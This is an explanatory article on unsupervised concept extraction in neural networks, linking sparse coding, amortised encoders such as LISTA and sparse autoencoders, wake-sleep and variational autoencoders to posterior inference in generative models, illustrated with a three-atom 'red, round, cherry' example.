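# Unsupervised concept extraction, generative modelling and amortised posterior inference: how the three are connected

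## Hidden concepts, generative models and encoders

Unsupervised concept extraction recovers hidden factors from data without labels that name them. The data may be photographs, recordings, or the numbers that a neural network computes on its way to an answer. Researchers call the factors concepts, or latent variables, and assume that they helped produce the data. The theory comes from two older subjects: generative modelling, which describes how unobserved causes could produce observable data, and posterior inference, which works back from an observation to its probable causes. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) join the two for neural networks by treating a concept extractor as posterior inference in a generative model, even when the extractor's designers never wrote such a model down. Most current methods also amortise the inference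 by training one network once and using it to infer the concepts for each observation in a single quick pass.

The same three questions apply to every method in this family, from the 1990s models of natural images to the extractors that researchers now train on language models: which generative model underlies the method, how closely the trained network approximates that model's posterior, and whether the data determine the concepts at all.

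### Activations and mixed neurons

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation for that input at that layer. If a layer computes 4,096 numbers for each word fragment of a text, each fragment's activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and each coordinate is loosely called a neuron.

The obvious way to understand such a network is to note what makes each neuron respond, and this sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons match one recognisable property of the input, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties are called polysemantic. A typical one, given as an illustration in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and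 proper names, depending on context.

One explanation is that the coordinates may have no special status. In some parts of a network, rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with an axis. The other explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

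Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. In one experiment they trained a network to pass five synthetic features, of unequal importance, through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, the features interfere, and one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Sparse features are seldom active at the same time, so the network can filter out most of the interference with a nonlinear step. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far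 fewer concepts than possible patterns of active concepts.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues left the question open, and four years later *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since they can also arise in networks with enough neurons for all their features. The success of an extraction method does not prove it either, because the same methods can return interpretable features where there is no superposition.

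### What an extractor should deliver

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for, and has labelled examples of it, can train a classifier on the activations. Unsupervised extraction is for cases where nobody has a list of the concepts to look for. For each activation, it should output a short list of the active concepts and how strongly each is active.

People want to identify concepts so that they can change a network's behaviour as well as interpret it. If a direction in the activation space corresponds to a concept, an engineer can steer the output by adding to or suppressing that direction while the network runs, or can try to remove a piece of knowledge altogether. Squires and Ravikumar describe all such interventions as extracting the concepts from the activation, changing them, and mapping the result back into an activation. Two extractors that find different concepts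 will therefore turn the same instruction, such as "remove this concept", into different changes to the network.

### The model and its posterior

Write c for the list of concept values and z for the observation, which may be an activation or any other kind of data. A generative model has two parts. The prior Q(c) is the assumed distribution of the concepts before anyone has observed anything. The decoder K(z | c) maps concepts to data, with or without noise. To produce an artificial observation, draw c from Q and then draw z from K given that c. Adding up over all possible concepts gives the distribution of data that the model implies:

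P(z) = Σ Q(c) K(z | c), with the sum running over c (an integral if the concepts are continuous).

Fitting the model means choosing Q and K so that P(z) matches the distribution of the real data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution of the concepts given an observation:

H(c | z) = K(z | c) Q(c) / P(z).

Extraction is tied to modelling because the prior and the decoder together determine the ideal extractor, H. An argument about which extractor is right is therefore an argument about which prior and decoder are right.

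Most methods in this field use a linear decoder. The observation is z = Dc, possibly plus noise, where the matrix D is the dictionary and each of its columns, called an atom, is the direction of one concept. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many lists c give the same z. To choose among them we need a further assumption, usually that the right list is a sparse code, in which only a few entries are nonzero. In the generative model, this assumption is part of the prior.

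A whole distribution over concepts is often more than a user wants, or can afford to compute. The MAP estimate (for maximum a posteriori) keeps only the most probable setting, the c that maximises

log K(z | c) + log Q(c).

P(z) drops out because it does not depend on c. When the decoder includes noise, the log K term is higher for concept values that reconstruct the observation closely, and the log Q term is higher for values that are more probable under the prior. The MAP estimate does not show how close the second most probable value was.

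Even the MAP estimate usually takes an iterative search that starts from scratch for each observation, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. An encoder is a trained function that maps an observation to concept values, or to a distribution over them, in one pass. Training one encoder for all observations is called amortised inference, because the heavy computation is done once, in training, and reused for every later observation. When the encoder returns a distribution, the standard training objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the log-likelihood log P(z). Maximising it trains the decoder and encoder together.

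Sharing an encoder saves computation but can make inference less accurate. The amortisation gap is the loss from using a shared encoder instead of optimising separately for each observation. The main present-day example of amortised inference is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that encodes an activation as a sparse code and reconstructs it with a linear decoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the SAE as amortised sparse inference, with a gap that vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

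Under superposition, even a linear decoder needs a nonlinear encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares two mathematical bounds for a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Nonlinear sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout with a small permitted error needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one. Both bounds were calculated with their unknown constants set to one, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

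### Three atoms in a plane

A very small case shows most of the difficulties. Let the data be points in the plane and let the dictionary have three atoms of length one:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1), d3 = (1, 1)/√2.

Suppose that d1 stands for "red", d2 for "round" and d3 for "cherry". The point (1, 1) can then be written as d1 + d2, meaning something red and round, or as √2 times d3, meaning a cherry.

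| | Pair code | Single code |
|---|---|---|
| Concept values (c1, c2, c3) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, √2) |
| Reconstruction | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active concepts | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | about 1.41 |
| Point after setting c1 to zero | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both codes reproduce the point perfectly, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. Mixtures of the two do equally well. For example, half of each gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), which also decodes to (1, 1). The choice of code matters when an engineer wants to delete "red", because this moves the point to (0, 1) under the pair code but leaves it at (1, 1) under the single code.

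Sparsity can be measured by the number of active atoms or by the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients. Both measures favour the single code here, but they can differ at other points. For example, the point (2, 1) is both 2 d1 + d2 and d1 + √2 d3. Each description uses two atoms, so the count does not distinguish them, but the sum of absolute values is lower for the description with d3 (about 2.41 against 3). The two measures correspond to different priors.

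The role of the prior is easiest to see when each concept is either on or off. Suppose d1 and d2 have strength 1 when on, d3 has strength √2 when on, and each is on with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The pair code then has prior probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the single code has prior probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Only these two codes give (1, 1), so by Bayes' rule the single code has posterior probability 90% and the pair code 10%. The MAP estimate is the single code.

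If d1 and d2 are still each on a tenth of the time, but always together, both codes now have prior probability 0.09, and the posterior is split evenly between them. The dictionary, the observation and the frequency of each individual concept are unchanged.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose an extractor wrongly outputs "cherry" for the point (1, 1). This mistake can have three different sources, each with a different remedy.

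The generative model may be wrong. If red and round always occur together but the model treats all concepts as independent, its posterior will put 90% probability on the single code, where the correct figure is 50%. Improving the encoder does not help, because even a perfect encoder would reproduce the wrong posterior. The decoder can also be wrong. Barez and colleagues list much evidence that networks represent some concepts in ways that single directions do not capture. Theory gives little guidance when the model is wrong, because identifiability results normally assume that the true distribution lies within the model class. Squires and Ravikumar list the case where it does not as an open problem.

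Even if the model is right, the encoder may approximate its posterior poorly. A crude encoder might take the inner product of the observation with each atom. For (1, 1) it returns (1, 1, √2), which activates all three concepts, and the decoder turns this into (2, 2). This error is visible in the reconstruction, but a low reconstruction error does not prove that inference is good. An encoder that always returned the pair code would reconstruct (1, 1) exactly and still contradict a posterior that puts 90% on the single code. A cleaner test keeps the prior and decoder fixed and replaces the encoder with a fresh search for each observation, so that any improvement can be attributed to the encoder's error. There is reason to expect such errors in practice, because Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that the nearly linear encoder of a typical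 SAE may be too simple to learn the solutions of the sparse coding problem.

The remaining possibility is that the data do not determine the concepts. Suppose two models use the same three atoms but different priors. Under one prior, the point (1, 1) always comes from the pair code, and under the other it always comes from the single code. If both models generate the same points with the same frequencies, no amount of data can distinguish them, even though their posteriors for (1, 1) contradict each other completely. In the split posterior above, a single, fully specified model left some uncertainty about one observation, whereas here the uncertainty is about which model to use.

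Identifiability rules this out. It requires that any two models in a stated class that fit the data distribution equally well have the same concepts, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the atoms. Whether this holds depends largely on the class. Without any restriction, a model with only d1 and d2 can fit any set of points in the plane by using the data distribution itself as its prior, and its "concepts" are then just the two coordinates. If the class instead allows only one active concept at a time, data from the three-atom model fall on three lines through the origin. Those lines give the atoms, and the code for (1, 1) is unique. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between uniqueness of the code for a given dictionary and uniqueness of the dictionary itself, either of which can fail.

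A natural check is to train the same extractor again from a different random start and compare the results. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement between such runs statistical identifiability, and reserves structural identifiability for recovery of the factors that produced the data. The true factors are unknown for a real network, so researchers can only test agreement. This is limited evidence that the concepts are correct, because an extractor with the wrong prior may return the same wrong concepts every time. Disagreement between runs may mean only that training stopped at different imperfect solutions.

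None of this guarantees that a person would recognise the result. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and do not require it to have a natural human description. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a protein-folding network that might learn a chemical structure its users do not at first understand. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept. A neuron that responds to both tigers and cars is then polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary that has no single word for the two. Interpretability researchers nevertheless often judge an extractor by how well its concepts match human ideas, whereas earlier researchers in sparse coding asked whether the decomposition was stable and did not consider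 its meaning. A set of concepts can meet either standard without meeting the other.

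## Sparse coding and the first trained encoders, 1995–2010

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. Simple cells, a class of neurons in the mammalian visual cortex, each respond to edges or bars at one place, orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested whether a single statistical goal, describing every image with few elements while preserving its information, could account for these responses.

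They assumed that a small patch of an image, written as a list of pixel values z, is approximately a weighted sum of atoms, Dc. The code c changes from patch to patch, while the dictionary D stays the same. They looked for the codes and the dictionary that minimise

E = ‖z − Dc‖² + λ Σ S(cᵢ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for the function S, with similar results. If two codes have the same sum of squares, all three functions give a smaller penalty to the one with its activity concentrated in few coefficients.

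Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps the dictionary fixed and uses an iterative search to find the code that minimises E for each patch. The second keeps the codes fixed and reduces the remaining error by changing the dictionary slightly, in proportion to (z − Dc)cᵀ averaged over many patches. Because the first step suppresses weak coefficients and the second corrects the resulting reconstruction error, the dictionary gradually moves towards atoms that can reconstruct the patches without those coefficients.

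Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes. After about 400,000 patches, the dictionary was stable and most atoms had become small, oriented patterns like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. By contrast, principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. The match with biology was approximate, as the learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real cells.

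They also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, including overlapping ones, so that they could compare the learned components with the true ones, which isn't possible with photographs. The dictionary started from random values, and the algorithm recovered the components. This is good evidence that the procedure works when images are sparse sums of fixed patterns, but it doesn't show that photographs have this structure.

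### Squared error and L1 as a MAP estimate

The cost E looks like an engineering compromise, but it follows from a generative model. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, worked out the connection, starting from an observation by Harpur and Prager. Suppose that the decoder adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each pixel. Then

−log K(z | c) = ‖z − Dc‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

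Suppose also that the concepts are independent and that each has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|cᵢ|/b). This density has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Then

−log Q(c) = Σ |cᵢ| / b + constant.

The MAP estimate minimises the sum of the two expressions. Multiplying that sum by σ², which does not move the minimum, leaves

½‖z − Dc‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|, with λ = σ²/b.

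This is squared error plus an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of absolute values. The weight λ is no longer arbitrary, since it rises with the noise and falls as the prior allows larger concept values. Other choices of S correspond to other priors. For example, log(1 + x²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution.

In the three-atom example with "red", "round" and "cherry", if λ = 0.1, the MAP estimate at the point (1, 1) has only "cherry" active, with a value of √2 − 0.1, or about 1.31. The penalty makes this single-atom code optimal, but also shrinks its value from the exact 1.41. This shrinkage affects every active concept in an L1 method.

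The Laplace prior has two weaknesses as a description of data. First, it treats the concepts as independent. Olshausen doubted that this holds for natural images and suggested priors that include dependencies between coefficients. Second, it does not generate sparse codes, because a draw from a Laplace distribution is often small but practically never exactly zero, which leaves every concept at least slightly active. The exact zeros in the output come from taking the peak of the posterior, and codes sampled from the posterior would not be sparse.

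### Why atoms need a fixed length

Learning the dictionary D by maximum likelihood, instead of taking it as given, means choosing the D that maximises log P(z), which involves an integral over all possible codes. Olshausen called this integral intractable and showed that the 1996 algorithm replaces it with the maximum value of the integrand, which occurs at the MAP code. He defended this shortcut for small noise and smooth, single-peaked functions.

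The shortcut leaves the length of the atoms undetermined. Evtimova and LeCun (2021) explain in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* that multiplying the dictionary by any number greater than one and dividing the code by the same number lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Unless the atoms' length is constrained, training therefore makes them ever longer and the codes ever smaller, and the penalty stops enforcing sparsity.

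One dimension is enough to see where the shortcut goes wrong. Let z = dc, without noise, and let c have a Laplace prior with b = 1. The exact density of the data is

P(z) = exp(−|z|/d) / (2d), for d > 0.

As d grows, the exponential rises towards one, but the factor 1/(2d) falls because the model spreads its probability over a wider range of data. Average log-likelihood is highest when d equals the average of |z|. The peak approximation keeps the exponential but drops the factor 1/d, so it always increases with d. Averaging over a spread of codes restores the penalty on large d. Olshausen derived a lower bound on the log-likelihood, of the kind now called the ELBO, which contains a term that penalises long atoms whenever the approximate posterior has nonzero width.

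The relative lengths of the atoms also affect which code the L1 method chooses. If the "red" atom in the three-atom example grows from (1, 0) to (3, 0), the pair code for (1, 1) needs only a third of a unit of it. The pair code's penalty falls from 2 to 1.33, below the single code's 1.41, and the method switches from "cherry" to "red and round". The length of an atom thus acts as a hidden part of the prior, because lengthening an atom lowers the penalty for using its concept.

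The usual remedy is to rescale every atom to length one after each update. Olshausen and Field instead adjusted the lengths so that all coefficients had equal variance, and Evtimova and LeCun required each coefficient to keep a minimum variance across the data, without constraining the dictionary. All three remedies stop the collapse, but they differ in how heavily they penalise rare concepts relative to common ones.

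### When a sparse code is unique

Fixing the lengths still leaves open whether a known dictionary gives each point only one sparse code, and whether the data allow only one dictionary. The first question matters most in the overcomplete case, where there are more atoms than dimensions. Olshausen and Field studied this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) and noted that the code is then no longer a linear function of the image, because overlapping atoms must compete.

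The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes, each with at most k active atoms, produced the same point, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. No such combination exists when k < spark/2, so a code with k active atoms is then the unique sparsest code for its point.

In the three-atom example, any two atoms are linearly independent, but all three are dependent because d1 + d2 = √2 d3, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are unique because 1 is less than half the spark, but codes with two are not. For example, the point (2, 1) can be written with two atoms in three ways: 2 d1 + d2, d1 + √2 d3, and 2√2 d3 − d2. The point (1, 1) has only one one-atom code, which uses d3 ("cherry"), although the point may have come from d1 and d2 together.

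Computing the spark of a large dictionary means searching through combinations of atoms, which soon becomes impossible. Mutual coherence, written μ, is easier to compute: it is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length one. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a code is unique if

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ).

For the three atoms, μ is about 0.71 and the bound is about 1.2, which again allows one active atom. When an exact code has fewer active atoms than the bound, minimising the L1 norm finds the sparsest one without a direct, combinatorial search.

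This test is easy to apply but pessimistic. The Welch bound, a lower limit on coherence, is about 0.0156 for a million unit-length atoms in 4,096 dimensions. Even the best possible dictionary of that size would therefore have this guarantee for at most 32 active atoms. Learned dictionaries do much worse because they often contain near-copies of the same pattern. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.9 reduces the guarantee to one active atom.

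The restricted isometry property, due to Candès and Tao, looks at groups of atoms instead of the worst pair. It holds with constant δ for k active atoms if

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every code c with at most k nonzero entries. In words, the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. If the property holds for 2k atoms with δ below 1, two different k-sparse codes can't land on the same point, because their difference has 2k entries at most and cannot map to zero. With a smaller δ, L1 minimisation also recovers the code, and moderate noise causes only a moderate error.

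Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once the number of dimensions is a modest multiple of k ln(m/k), where m is the number of atoms. For 100 active concepts out of a million, k ln(m/k) is about 920, the figure in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' comparison of nonlinear and linear readouts. But trained dictionaries are not random, and checking whether a particular dictionary has the property is computationally hard.

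On the second question, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that sufficiently varied data determine the dictionary, up to the order, scale and sign of its atoms. The theorem requires that the data contain no noise, every observation use exactly k atoms with k < spark/2, every possible group of k atoms produce at least k + 1 observations, and these observations have no accidental linear dependencies. In the three-atom example, two points on each of the three lines are enough when one atom is active, but the theorem does not apply when two are active.

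The requirement to observe every group of atoms is hard to meet. With 400 atoms and three active at a time, there are about 10.6 million groups, so the theorem requires more than 42 million observations. With five active, it requires about 500 billion. If some concepts never occur together, no amount of data will satisfy the condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so if they fail, the dictionary is no longer guaranteed to be unique, though it may still be.

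### Computing the code

Greedy methods build a sparse code one atom at a time. Orthogonal matching pursuit starts with the observation as its residual and picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the residual. It then refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares and subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the observation to get a new residual. It repeats these steps until it has used a set number of atoms or the residual is small enough. The coherence condition guarantees that the method recovers the right code.

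At (1, 1) the method picks d3 and finishes in one step. At (2, 1) it also picks d3 first, because its inner product is 2.12, against 2 for d1 and 1 for d2. The residual is then (0.5, −0.5), on which d1 and d2 tie. Whichever it picks next, it will reproduce the point exactly without trying 2 d1 + d2. If the point came from that combination, the method has wrongly added a cherry.

The standard solver for the L1 problem is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Starting from c = 0, it repeats

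c ← soft(c + (1/L) Dᵀ(z − Dc), λ/L).

The first part takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error. The function soft(v, θ) then moves each entry of v towards zero by θ and sets it to zero if its absolute value is below θ. The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the steps small enough for the iteration to converge.

In the three-atom example, L can be 2. At (1, 1), with λ = 0.1, the first step gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.66), so all three concepts are active. Each later step moves a little weight from the first two to the third, and ISTA takes 63 steps in total to bring "red" and "round" to exactly zero. Nearly all of these steps are spent on explaining away, where one active concept removes the need for others that could account for the same data. A faster variant, FISTA, adds momentum to the steps but still has to start again for every observation.

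### The Helmholtz machine and wake-sleep

Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel introduced the Helmholtz machine in 1995, before sparse coding appeared. It was the first generative model trained together with a recognition network, now called an encoder. The machine has several layers of binary units. Connections running down the layers form the generative model, which draws the top layer from a prior and uses each layer to produce the one below. Separate connections running up the layers form the recognition network, which infers the hidden causes, represented by the hidden units, directly from the data.

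*The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) gave a simple way to train both sets of connections without labels, by alternating between two phases.

1. In the wake phase, the network receives a real observation z. The recognition connections draw values c for the hidden units, layer by layer. The generative connections then change so that, given these values, they would be more likely to produce the activity in each layer below.
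2. In the sleep phase, the network receives no data. The generative connections draw hidden values c from the prior and produce an artificial observation z. The recognition connections then change so that, given this z, they would be more likely to recover the hidden values behind it.

Each phase uses one set of connections to produce training targets for the other. The update for a connection depends only on the sending unit's activity and the difference between the receiving unit's state and its predicted probability, so no error signal has to travel back through the network.

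Write q(c | z) for the encoder's distribution. In the sleep phase the true causes of each artificial observation are known, and training maximises the average of log q(c | z) over these pairs. For a given z, the causes in such pairs follow the model's exact posterior H(c | z). Maximising the average is therefore the same as minimising

KL(H ‖ q) = Σ H(c | z) log [H(c | z) / q(c | z)],

averaged over the observations that the model generates. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from H to q, is zero only when the two distributions agree. With a flexible enough encoder, the sleep phase would deliver the exact posterior.

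It falls short of this in practice for two reasons. First, the encoder trains on observations generated by the model, which early in training look little like the real data it will be used on. Second, the encoder treats the units within a layer as independent given the layer below. In the three-atom example with independent binary concepts, the posterior at (1, 1) gives "cherry" 90% and "red and round" 10%. The best such encoder under the sleep objective matches the correct probability for each concept separately, turning on "red" and "round" with probability 0.1 each and "cherry" with probability 0.9. Draws from it give "cherry" alone 73% of the time and "red and round" 0.1% of the time. The remaining 27% are codes that do not decode to (1, 1), such as "red cherry" or no concepts at all.

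The wake phase works better with a different encoder. It improves the generative connections by raising a lower bound on log P(z), which falls short of the true value by KL(q ‖ H), the sleep-phase divergence with its two distributions exchanged. This divergence severely penalises an encoder for proposing codes that the posterior rules out. Under it, the best encoder with independent units would always return "cherry" and ignore the other 10%. Because the two phases minimise different quantities, wake-sleep does not maximise a single objective, and a sleep step can make the bound worse. Variational autoencoders later removed this conflict by training both the encoder and the generative model on the bound.

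### Learning to predict sparse codes

Sparse coding researchers turned to trained encoders for a different reason. They already had a dictionary and a solver that worked, but searching for the code of every patch in an image was too slow for practical object recognition.

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, proposed predictive sparse decomposition. Their encoder is a single layer, F(z) = G tanh(Wz + a), in which W is a matrix, a is a list of offsets and G rescales each output separately. They trained it with the dictionary, on the loss

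‖z − Dc‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ| + α‖c − F(z)‖².

For each patch, a search starting from the encoder's guess finds the c that minimises this loss. Training then updates the dictionary and the encoder by one gradient step each to better fit that code, and rescales the atoms to length one. After training, the encoder produces a code without the search.

The last term moves the code towards the encoder's prediction as well as the prediction towards the code. If a patch has several equally good sparse codes, training therefore favours the one that the encoder can predict most easily. The dictionary adapts to these codes, so the encoder helps determine the concepts.

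The constant α sets the strength of this influence. When α is zero, the method is ordinary sparse coding with a separately trained encoder. As α grows without limit, the code must equal the encoder's output, and the result resembles a sparse autoencoder. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that this limit gave good features when there were about as many atoms as input dimensions, but that a finite α gave better features for highly overcomplete codes. They mention these experiments without reporting numbers, so the finding is suggestive at most, but it concerns the regime in which researchers now use sparse autoencoders.

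On patches of 9 × 9 pixels with 64 atoms, the encoder was more than 100 times faster than feature sign, an exact solver for the L1 problem. But its codes approximated the exact codes poorly, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.1 decibels, so the variance of the error was about half that of the exact codes. An encoder trained separately to copy the exact codes did about as poorly, at 3.2 decibels, so joint training did not cause the poor approximation.

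The fast codes nevertheless gave better object recognition than the exact ones. On handwritten digits, the method also had the best recognition accuracy of those compared, despite having the worst reconstruction error. This may be because the encoder's outputs were more stable. On a test video, they changed sign between neighbouring frames less often than the exact codes did. A classifier may benefit from codes that vary smoothly, however far they are from the MAP estimate, so recognition accuracy is weak evidence that an encoder has inferred the right concepts.

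In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) traced the inaccuracy to the encoder's single layer. Suppose two atoms are edges with nearly the same orientation and the image contains the first. A good code uses the first atom and leaves the second at zero. A one-layer encoder computes each output separately, so it activates both, like the inner-product encoder that turned on all three concepts at (1, 1). A second difficulty is that the tanh function is steepest near zero, so small inputs rarely produce outputs of zero.

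Their solution was to give the encoder the form of the solver. One can rearrange the ISTA step as

c(t + 1) = soft(Wz + S c(t), θ),

with W = Dᵀ/L, S = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L. The matrix S carries the competition between concepts. In the three-atom example its entry between "red" and "cherry" is −0.35, so activity in one reduces the other at the next step. Learned ISTA, or LISTA, keeps this update but runs it for a small, fixed number of steps and treats W, S and θ as trainable parameters, shared across the steps. Training first computes the optimal code c* for each example with a conventional solver and then minimises ½‖c* − c(T)‖² by backpropagation, where c(T) is the output after the last step.

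Gregor and LeCun trained it on image patches of 10 × 10 pixels, using dictionaries of 100 or 400 atoms. Each dictionary stayed fixed during training, so the squared distance to the optimal code measures only the encoder's error.

| Method | Error, 100 atoms | Error, 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, tanh | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One layer, soft threshold | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
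| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |

Replacing tanh with the soft threshold removed more than half of the encoder's error, and one step of competition halved the remaining error. FISTA needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA with a dictionary of 100 atoms, and 35 steps with 400 atoms. The overcomplete 400-atom dictionary was harder to amortise, as seven steps of LISTA removed only 66% of the soft-threshold encoder's error, compared with 84% for 100 atoms.

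LISTA can beat ISTA and FISTA, despite their proven convergence rates, because it only has to work on inputs like those it trained on. Moreau and Bruna (2016) point out that ISTA and FISTA are optimal within a general class of methods but make no use of the particular problem or the distribution of the data. LISTA's specialisation is also its main limitation, since Gregor and LeCun offer no guarantee that the encoder approaches the optimal code if it runs for more steps than it had in training.

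A second encoder in the same paper imitates a solver that updates one coefficient at a time. Its results on handwritten digits, coded in overlapping patches, give an idea of how much the remaining error affects recognition. Classification error was 1.33% with exact codes, 1.42% with ten steps of this encoder, and 1.66% with the encoder with no competition steps.

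## Variational autoencoders and the errors of an amortised posterior, 2013–2018

Around the end of 2013, two groups independently found a practical way to train the encoder and the generative model on a single objective, which wake-sleep had lacked. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, called the resulting network a variational autoencoder (VAE). Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, developed nearly the same method for models with several layers of hidden variables.

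The standard VAE uses a prior Q(c) in which the concepts are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, so the prior does not favour sparse codes. The decoder K(z | c) is a neural network, and the encoder q(c | z) is a second network that returns a mean and a variance for each concept.

### One bound for both networks

By Bayes' rule, P(z) = K(z | c) Q(c) / H(c | z) for every possible c. Take logarithms, add and subtract log q(c | z), and average over values of c drawn from the encoder. The left side does not depend on c, so it stays as it is:

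log P(z) = E[log K(z | c) + log Q(c) − log q(c | z)] + KL(q ‖ H).

The average on the right is the ELBO, written L. A KL divergence is never negative, so L can't exceed the log-likelihood, log P(z), and the two are equal only when the encoder returns the exact posterior. For a given model, the gap between them is exactly the encoder's error.

Neither log P(z) nor KL(q ‖ H) is usually computable, because both involve the sum or integral over all codes. But L contains only the prior, the decoder and the encoder, and training can maximise it directly. Grouping its terms differently gives

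L = E[log K(z | c)] − KL(q ‖ Q).

The first term is higher when codes from the encoder reconstruct the observation well. The second penalises the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior. For a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior, this penalty has the closed form ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²), where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the encoder's mean and variance for concept i.

The MAP estimate in sparse coding is the single code that maximises log K + log Q. The ELBO averages the same quantity over the encoder's distribution of codes and adds that distribution's entropy, −E[log q]. For continuous concepts, this entropy falls without limit as the distribution narrows to a point, so the distribution that maximises the ELBO keeps some width.

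### Gradients through a random draw

Training by gradient ascent requires the gradient of L with respect to the encoder's parameters, but L is an average over random draws of c, and their distribution depends on those parameters. A general-purpose estimator draws c, evaluates the quantity being averaged, and multiplies it by the gradient of log q(c | z). Kingma and Welling rejected this estimator because its variance is too high for practical use.

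Their alternative, the reparameterisation trick, moves the randomness outside the network. The encoder computes μ and σ, a random number generator supplies ε from a standard Gaussian, and the code is

c = μ + σε.

With ε held fixed, c is a smooth function of μ and σ, so ordinary backpropagation can carry the gradient from the decoder through c into the encoder.

For example, suppose c has mean μ and variance one, and we want to estimate the slope of the average of c² at μ = 1, which is 2. The general estimator, c²(c − μ), has variance 30. The reparameterised one, 2c, has variance 4 because it uses the slope of c², so it needs less than a seventh as many draws for the same precision. In their experiments, Kingma and Welling found that one draw per observation was enough if each training step averaged over about 100 observations.

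Rezende and colleagues derived equivalent gradients from older identities for Gaussian averages. The trick also works for the Laplace distribution and many other continuous distributions, but not for concepts that are either on or off, like those in the three-atom example. A small change in the probability of "cherry" either leaves a given draw unchanged or flips it between 0 and 1, so the draw has no useful slope.

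### The approximation gap and the amortisation gap

The encoder's error has two possible causes. It can only return distributions from some family, usually independent Gaussians, and the posterior may not belong to that family. It may also fail to return the family's best member. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured these errors separately. If q* is the family member with the highest ELBO for a particular observation, then

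log P(z) − L[q] = (log P(z) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortisation gap. Both are measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

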